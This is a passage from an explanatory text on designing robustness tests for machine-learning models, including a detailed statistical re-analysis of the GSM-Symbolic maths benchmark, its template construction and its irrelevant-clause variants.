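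Models trained on pairs of a vulnerable function and its fix reached 59.8% on new pairs but only 55.9% on the standard test, so learning to tell the two apart in this dataset did not give them a general ability to find flaws. These models are small by current standards, and the percentages do not apply to newer ones, but the two procedures do not depend on the type of model.

### Test transformations that resemble the training

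A test can still depend on what a model saw in training, even if the exact test transformation was left out. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained classifiers on various augmentations, none of which included blur, and tested them on motion blur. Training with shifts and similar geometric changes improved accuracy on the blurred pictures, while training with colour changes did not. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of a picture, and overlaid copies in slightly different positions look like blur.

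To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues ran pictures through a trained network before and after a transformation t, and recorded the average change in the network's internal representation. Call this average v(t). The distance from a set of training augmentations A to a type of test damage C is

d(A, C) = the smallest value of ‖v(a) − average v(c)‖ over all a in A,

where the average is over random examples c of the damage. They took the smallest distance because a few similar training examples can be enough. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and a type of speckled noise, the error on noisy pictures stayed low until the share of noise in the mixture was almost zero.

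The researchers then trained models on 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of 15 types of corruption, the rank correlation between a model's error and the distance from its training augmentations to the corruption was above 0.6, so models did better on corruptions that resembled something in their training. On a new set of corruptions that the researchers built to be unlike the existing ones, augmentation methods designed for robustness lost much of their advantage, though some still helped.

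This changes how to read the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, who point out that neither AugMix nor DeepAugment contains the damage used in ImageNet-C. But AugMix overlays shifted copies of an image, which would help explain why the gain was so much larger on synthetic blur than on real blur. The issue still matters because *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach to making models robust to image damage.

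The same problem now arises when language models train on problem generators. GSM-Symbolic, a program that produces variants of grade-school maths problems, began as a test of mathematical reasoning. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, used a version of it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewarding the model for right answers. Their version comes from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generators meant for both training and evaluation. Testing on the same generator is a sensible way to compare two training methods, which was their aim. But a high score from a model trained this way is an ordinary held-out result, because the test problems have new names and numbers but come from the distribution the model trained on.

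### Keeping a test informative

The first precaution is to hold back whole kinds of transformation from training. A tester working with code might sort the transformations into renaming, reordering, insertion and removal, then have the developer train on three groups and test on the fourth. Suppose a model loses 10 points on every group before this training. If it then loses 1 point on the three training groups and 9 on the fourth, it has learned to handle those three kinds of edit and little more. If it loses only 3 on the fourth, the training has had a broader effect. Repeating the experiment with each group held back in turn shows whether the result depends on which group was left out. The tester should group transformations by their effect on the input, because two with different names may change it in similar ways.

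A held-back test also becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose between models. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 400 items and keeps the best. If every version has a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, each score has a standard error of 2 points, and the best of the 20 will score nearly 84% on average. Risse and Böhme's study has a mild form of this problem, because they compared each model's highest test accuracy over ten rounds of training. They did so in every condition, so the comparisons between conditions are less biased than the scores themselves.

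Generating new items solves only part of the problem. If the developer sees that the model fails on typing errors and adds them to the training data, new typing errors will no longer test an unfamiliar kind of change. The tester should therefore keep several kinds of variant in reserve, use each for one final decision, and then move it to the development set.

A test report should also describe what the model may have trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures cut one network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But people post many drawings and paintings on Instagram, so the renditions in ImageNet-R may not have been new to the network. Testers usually can't inspect a commercial language model's training data, but they can record when the source items, the variants and the generator became public, and whether the generator is part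 of a known training collection. If the developer won't say whether the model trained on it, the tester should note that in the report.

Finally, a tester who wants to predict performance in use should sample variants in the proportions expected there. Suppose 90% of the messages to a support service are clean text, 8% contain typing errors and 2% are rough transcripts of speech, and a model gets 95%, 90% and 60% of these right. Its expected accuracy is

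0.90 × 95 + 0.08 × 90 + 0.02 × 60 = 93.9%.

Weighting the three kinds equally would give 81.7%, which doesn't describe any real users. The report should still include the separate scores, because people who rely on speech will have a much worse experience than the average suggests. The tester should then label a few hundred real messages of each kind and compare. If the model gets 90% of the messages with artificial typing errors right but only 75% of those with real ones, the artificial errors are a poor substitute, and the prediction needs to use the real messages.

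## A full worked case: grade-school mathematics in GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models that do well on GSM8K can solve the same problems with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse, and all of them did worse again, usually by a wide margin, when a problem also contained an irrelevant remark. The researchers concluded that the models were probably imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. Others have since re-analysed the paper's results, rerun the main test and rebuilt the part with the irrelevant remarks.

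### From a problem to a template

Here is an invented problem in the style of GSM8K:

"Nadia bakes 48 rolls. One quarter of them sell in the morning and another 15 in the afternoon. How many are left?"

The answer is 48 − 12 − 15 = 21. To turn the problem into a template, a tester replaces the name, the food and the numbers with variables and lists the values that each may take:

| Variable | Original value | Allowed values |
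|---|---|---|
| Name | Nadia | Any from a list of first names |
| Food | Rolls | Rolls, muffins, samosas |
| n, the number baked | 48 | 20 to 100 |
| d, where 1/d sell in the morning | 4 | 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| s, the number sold in the afternoon | 15 | 5 to 40 |

The template also needs two conditions. First, d must divide n, because nobody sells a fraction of a roll. Second, s must be less than n − n/d, the number left at midday. The answer is then

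n − n/d − s.

A program draws values at random and discards any draw that breaks a condition. If it draws Omar, samosas, n = 60, d = 3 and s = 22, the answer is 60 − 20 − 22 = 18. It would discard n = 50 with d = 4, because 50 / 4 is 12.5 rolls, and n = 20 with d = 2 and s = 15, because the answer would be −5.

If the template and its formula are correct, every answer is correct too. The test is an invariance test when only the names change, but when the numbers change, the answer also changes, by a rule the tester knows.

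Mirzadeh and colleagues used several checks to catch faulty templates. A program confirmed that none of the original values remained in the text, that those values met the template's conditions, and that the formula gave the original answer. The researchers then read ten random variants from each template. After running the models, they reread every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

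If somebody wrote the formula for the baking problem as n − 12 − s, it would give 21 for the original and so pass the automatic checks, but it would be wrong whenever n/d is not 12. Someone who worked out the answers to ten variants would almost certainly notice the error. The final check is weaker, because two of 25 models may agree with a wrong answer by chance.

None of these checks compares the difficulty of the variants with the difficulty of the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to test logic rather than arithmetic, so they chose number ranges close to those in GSM8K. But conditions such as divisibility rule out many draws, so they had to widen the ranges slightly to get enough variants from each template.

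### The reported results

They made templates from 100 problems chosen at random from GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, and generated 50 variants from each. They arranged the 5,000 variants into 50 sets, with one variant from each template in every set. The models were 21 open-weight ones with up to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Llama families, and four from OpenAI. All date from 2024 or earlier. Each prompt contained eight solved problems and an instruction to think step by step. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

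| Model | Original 100 problems | Variants | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-trained | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that a model's score in the main test varied from set to set. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. A model's score on the original problems tended to be near the top of its range, as it would be if some of those problems had been in the training data.

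The researchers also changed names and numbers separately. When they changed only the names, each model's score varied between sets, but its average stayed close to its score on the original questions. Changing only the numbers lowered the averages more and increased the variation, and changing both had the largest effect. The researchers found it striking that changing names affected scores at all, since they would not expect this of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics.

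Another experiment added one or two steps to each problem. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra step and to 41.8% with two, while GPT-4o's fell less, from 94.9% to 93.9% and then to 88.0%. The extra steps make the problems harder, so these drops don't show whether a model depends on irrelevant features.

The irrelevant-clause test, GSM-NoOp, produced the largest drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted them and answered 185. The paper's headline loss of 65% corresponds to Phi-3-mini's fall, in percentage points, from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp.

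Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to help the models by adding eight solved versions of the same problem to the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause. This made little difference for the models they highlight, although some weaker models improved a lot. Solved examples of other problems with irrelevant clauses did not help either.

GSM-Symbolic hypothesises from these results that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

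### How much variation to expect

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) examined the statistics in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They began with the variation between sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had found surprising. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its score has a standard deviation of

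√(p(1 − p)/100).

For Gemma 2 9B, p is about 0.791, which gives a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The published figure is 3.0, so the scores varied less than this simple calculation predicts. This is partly because every set contains the same 100 templates, and a template that the model always solves adds no variation.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average score had fallen and found a significant drop for an overwhelming majority of the models they checked. Their test treats the score on the original problems as exact, but that score comes from only 100 answers. If Gemma's true accuracy on such problems was 79.1%, its score on any 100 of them would have a standard error of 4.1 points. The gap of 7.9 points is then 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

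Ivanova and colleagues used a test that allows for this uncertainty and found that only four of the 25 models' scores had changed significantly. Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did better. They also looked for a shared trend among seven models, one from each family or version line they considered independent. A difference this consistent would arise by chance 4.7% of the time when they used the largest model from each, and 7.8% of the time when they used the smallest. They had only the published averages, so they couldn't pair each variant with its source item, which would have made their tests more sensitive.

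Ivanova and colleagues also noticed a flaw in the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an example. The original problem is about a child with 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template allows 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so both numbers are always larger than in the original problem, and the template cannot generate that problem. To estimate how much this might matter, Ivanova and colleagues measured how accurately two models add numbers of different sizes. For Phi-3.5-mini, they estimated an 82.1% chance of getting all three of the problem's sums right with the template's numbers, and 86.6% with numbers nearer the originals. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

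We can't tell from one template what happened in the other 99, and Mirzadeh and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They extracted the equations from Gemma 2 9B's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a solution takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 0.989⁴ ≈ 95.7% to 0.983⁴ ≈ 93.4%. Arithmetic errors would then explain about 2 points of that model's 7.9-point drop.

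In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that somebody who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it contains, so scores on renamed problems should hardly vary. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed a renamed problem after solving the original. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain this, because Gemma always chose the most likely next token. Their argument about the variation is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the average score fell.

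### A separate difficulty for every template

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the 21 open-weight models again, so they had the result for every question. They analysed each language model's results with a mixed-effects model. If p is the probability of a right answer to a question from template i, then

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + uᵢ + bV.

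V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. The number a sets the general level, uᵢ is how much easier or harder template i is than average, and b is the effect of being a variant. The odds of a right answer are p/(1 − p), so moving from an original to a variant multiplies them by eᵇ.

For the base version of Gemma 2 9B, eᵇ was 0.43. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of solving a template's original question, which is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.43 gives odds of 1.72 to 1 for a variant, or a 63% chance. On an easier template with a 98% chance, the odds fall from 49 to 1 to about 21 to 1, which is still a 95.5% chance. The same effect can therefore lower a model's accuracy by many points on hard templates and only a few on easy ones.

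To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues resampled whole families 2,000 times and fitted the statistical model to each new sample. Eight of the 20 language models did significantly worse on the variants, losing 6.9 to 20.3 points, and none did significantly better. The team's first analysis, which fitted the statistical model once and relied on a normal approximation, had found ten significant differences. One of the two extra results came from a calculation that had not converged.

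Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average loss across all 20 was 5.3 points. After a correction for running 20 tests, which raises the chance of a false positive, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. The models share the same 100 source items, so their results are not independent, but together they suggest a modest decline. With one answer to each of 100 originals, the test could not reliably detect such a decline in a single model, so a non-significant result does not show that a model had no drop. For the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, the estimates were compatible with anything from a large fall in the odds of a correct answer to an 81% rise. Using more of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems would have narrowed that range.

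The original table also appears to contain copying errors. Several of the models come in two versions, a base model and one with extra training to follow instructions. For five of these pairs, Mirzadeh and colleagues report exactly the same average and standard deviation on the variants for both versions. Długosz and colleagues found different scores for the two versions in every pair.

| Base model | Originals and variants, 2024 | Originals and variants, 2026 |
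|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 50.0% and 25.6% | 48.0% and 47.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0% and 74.6% | 55.0% and 47.4% |

The 2024 figures for the variants probably belong to the instruction-trained versions. If so, the largest drop in the original table (24.4 points, for Gemma 7B) was not real, and neither was the only large gain. Two of the four significant results that Ivanova and colleagues found depend on these rows. Długosz and colleagues attribute the mismatches mainly to changes in model versions and small differences in the prompt. Both may have contributed, but the four largest mismatches on the variants all involve base models with repeated figures.

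### Larger numbers and different prompts

Długosz and colleagues then extracted all the whole numbers written as digits in the original problems and the variants. The numbers in the variants tended to be larger: the share below a given size was up to 12 percentage points lower than in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed a rise in three-digit answers but judged that the range had not increased significantly.

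To see whether this explained the drops, Długosz and colleagues gave every problem a score,

γ = the sum of log₁₀ m over all the whole numbers m in its text,

where zeros count as 1. For the baking problem, γ is log₁₀ 48 + log₁₀ 15 ≈ 2.86, because "one quarter" is in words. Multiplying a number by ten adds 1. They put γ into the mixed-effects model as a further term, so that b would measure the effect of being a variant among problems with equally large numbers.

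After this change, the drop was still significant for four of the eight models: Phi-2, Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral 7B and Llama 3 8B. It was not significant for the other four, but that doesn't mean larger numbers explained their losses. For Phi-3.5-mini, the factor eᵇ moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so about half of the effect on the log scale disappeared. For Gemma 2B, it moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the result had already been close to the significance threshold.

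The researchers also changed the solved examples in the prompt. One version reworded the solutions, and another divided each into sections for the given facts, the quantity to find and the solution. In the other two, the model had to write a short Python program, and the computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of these four prompts. The table gives each model's score on the originals, followed by its score on the variants.

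| Model | Original prompt | Solution in sections | Short Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0%, 39.7% | 63.0%, 46.0% | 63.0%, 66.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0%, 61.1% | 72.0%, 71.2% | 68.0%, 65.8% |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0%, 75.1% | 78.0%, 77.7% | 75.0%, 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0%, 47.4% | 16.0%, 13.2% | 48.0%, 55.1% |

Gemma 2 9B gained 10 points on the variants when prompted to write its solutions in sections, so its earlier loss did not reflect a fixed limit on what it could solve. Llama 3 8B's smaller gap with the same prompt was not an improvement, because the model failed most of the problems and often returned an empty answer.

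With a computer doing the arithmetic, Phi-2's score rose by 27 points on the variants but only 3 on the originals. Długosz and colleagues infer that Phi-2 understands the problems but calculates badly. That fits the gain on the variants, but a model that calculates badly should also have gained more on the originals, unless their numbers were much easier. Most of Phi-2's drop from the originals to the variants remained after adjusting for the size of the numbers. Phi-2 may have memorised some of the original calculations during training, which would hide its weak arithmetic on those problems.

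Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drop in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral other than patterns learned in training. They acknowledge that they inferred the causes from behaviour alone, and that the models may simply be sensitive to prompt format.

All 20 of these models are small and old. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, Kutakh (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from 2025, on 1,000 of the variants and their source items. It scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the variants, with 18 breaks and 5 repairs. The 1,000 pairs come from at most 100 templates, so the 18 breaks may come from only a few of them. The dataset was also public before the model's training data ended. Still, the 1.3-point drop is similar to the 2.3-point drop that Singh and colleagues found with newly written stories. Writing programs did not make Haiku more robust, probably because it already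 made few arithmetic mistakes.

Kutakh also describes a problem that the model failed in every instance. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long, the flowers grow 12 inches wide, and there must be 1.5 feet between every plant. Pat already owns 17 flowers and buys the rest at $6 each. The answer key has $342, which is what Pat would pay if each flower took up 1.5 feet in total:

(111/1.5 − 17) × $6 = $342.

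Haiku answered about $162, which assumes 2.5 feet for each flower and its gap. That is at least as good a reading of the text. Kutakh suggests that the model misunderstood the problem, but also recommends giving such problems to people.

### Rebuilding the irrelevant-clause test

The irrelevant-clause results do not have the same statistical weakness, because Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse with the clauses. However, the clauses may not have been truly irrelevant.

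Readers of a maths problem expect its details to matter. In one of the paper's three examples, the extra detail is indisputably irrelevant. Liam is buying school supplies at stated prices, and the problem asks what he should pay now, mentioning that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. A much less clear example asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. The expected answer is the $60 difference between the two purchases, but the word "if" makes it natural to leave out the donated items, as o1-mini and o1-preview both did when they answered $39.

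The attempt to help the models with solved examples is also hard to interpret. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a model that relies on matching patterns should benefit from eight solutions to the same problem, because it could copy their steps and ignore the new clause. But when a clause appears only in the ninth version, a careful reader might suppose that somebody added it on purpose. Ivanova and colleagues suggest telling the model that some of the information may be irrelevant, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

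Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the items with irrelevant clauses, so researchers who repeated the test in March 2026 had to make their own. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a clause for each of 1,000 variants, ten from every template, using the three published examples as a guide. Removing malformed results left 945 items. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy on these items much as the models in the original paper had.

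GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked whether the clauses were really irrelevant. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) as irrelevant. For example, it kept a discount for orders of at least 50 when the customer was buying fewer, but rejected a remark that three of a basketball player's three-point baskets had later counted as two-pointers, which could affect the total. On the 117 remaining items, the three models tested lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. The same was true of the larger set selected by Claude Opus 4.6.

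The researchers included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which dates from the period of the original study. It also coped with the clauses that had passed the audit, so progress since 2024 cannot explain the result.

However, nobody outside the original team can find out how many of the original clauses were ambiguous. Losses before the audit were similar in both studies, which suggests that the two collections were alike, but different mixtures of ambiguous and difficult items could produce the same loss.

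The auditors also agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32. Opus kept 36% of the items and GPT-5.5 kept 12%. If the kappa refers to the decision to keep or remove an item, most of the disagreement was about how strict to be. At those rates, kappa can't go much above 0.4, even if Opus kept every item that GPT-5.5 kept. A kappa of 0.32 would mean that Opus removed only about 15 of the 117 items that GPT-5.5 kept. The 117 therefore look like a reasonable core of clear cases, but we still don't know whether the other 828 were invalid.

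Filtering may also have removed the hard items along with the invalid ones. A model inclined to subtract the small kiwis is also likely to judge the remark about them relevant. The audit would then discard the item, even though a person would have no trouble with it. Many of the surviving clauses may be easy to ignore because they include a reason to ignore them, as the bulk discount does. The sample is also small. Two points on 117 items is about two answers, so the test rules out a loss of 30 points but could easily miss a loss of 3.

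Human answers would be the best evidence of whether these items are fair tests. The kiwi problem is fair if nearly everyone who sees it answers 190, regardless of how GPT-5.5 interprets the clause, but not if a third of them answer 185. Neither study reports giving the items to people in this way.

Until somebody does, the formula for invalid variants gives a rough idea of how much of the loss ambiguity could explain. GPT-4o's score fell 31.8 points from 94.9%. Even if it gave the expected answer to none of the invalid items, at least 31.8/94.9, or 34%, of the items would have to be invalid to account for the whole loss. GPT-5.5 rejected 88% of the new items and Opus rejected 64%, both far above 34%. Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%, which would require at least 78% of the items to be invalid. That is more than Opus rejected, so if its stricter view of what counts as invalid is closer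 to the truth for the original items, Phi-3-mini must also have failed many fair questions.

### Which findings hold up

The drop with new names and numbers is well established only for Phi-2. Other small open-weight models of 2024 probably had a modest drop too, and larger numbers caused part of it in some of them. GPT-4o and o1-mini showed no sign of a drop, as GPT-4o's average fell by only 0.1 points and o1-mini scored 1.5 points higher on the variants. The finding that new names alone can change a small model's answers also stands, but it still depends on the original experiment because Długosz and colleagues did not test names separately.

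The irrelevant clauses did mislead models, including o1-preview on the school supplies problem. The large average drops in accuracy for GPT-4o and the two newer Claude models seem to come mostly from clauses that a sensible reader might have used. Ambiguity is less likely to fully explain the smallest models' drops, but nobody has retested those models with audited clauses.

None of this supports the general conclusion about reasoning. Gemma 2 9B solved 79% of the variants, and it could not have done so by repeating the original answers, because the numbers had changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue instead that models imitate solution steps they have seen. But people also solve routine problems by correctly applying familiar steps to new numbers. To distinguish imitation from reasoning, a test needs a case where they would lead to different answers. The irrelevant clauses could have provided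 one, but only if readers agreed that the clauses were irrelevant.

A tester could have caught most of the problems in this case with steps that cost little:

| Problem | Step | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| A doubtful answer to a source item | Before writing the template | Having two people solve the item without the key |
| Larger numbers in the variants | Generating the variants | Comparing the numbers in the two collections, and checking that each template's ranges include the original values |
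| Clauses that may be relevant | Checking the variants | Giving people the altered items, mixed with unaltered ones |
| Repeated rows in the results | Recording the results | Searching for identical averages and standard deviations |
| An original score treated as exact | Measuring the effect | Resampling whole families, originals included |
| Arithmetic or format mistaken for poor reasoning | Looking for the cause | Letting a computer do the sums, and trying a second prompt |
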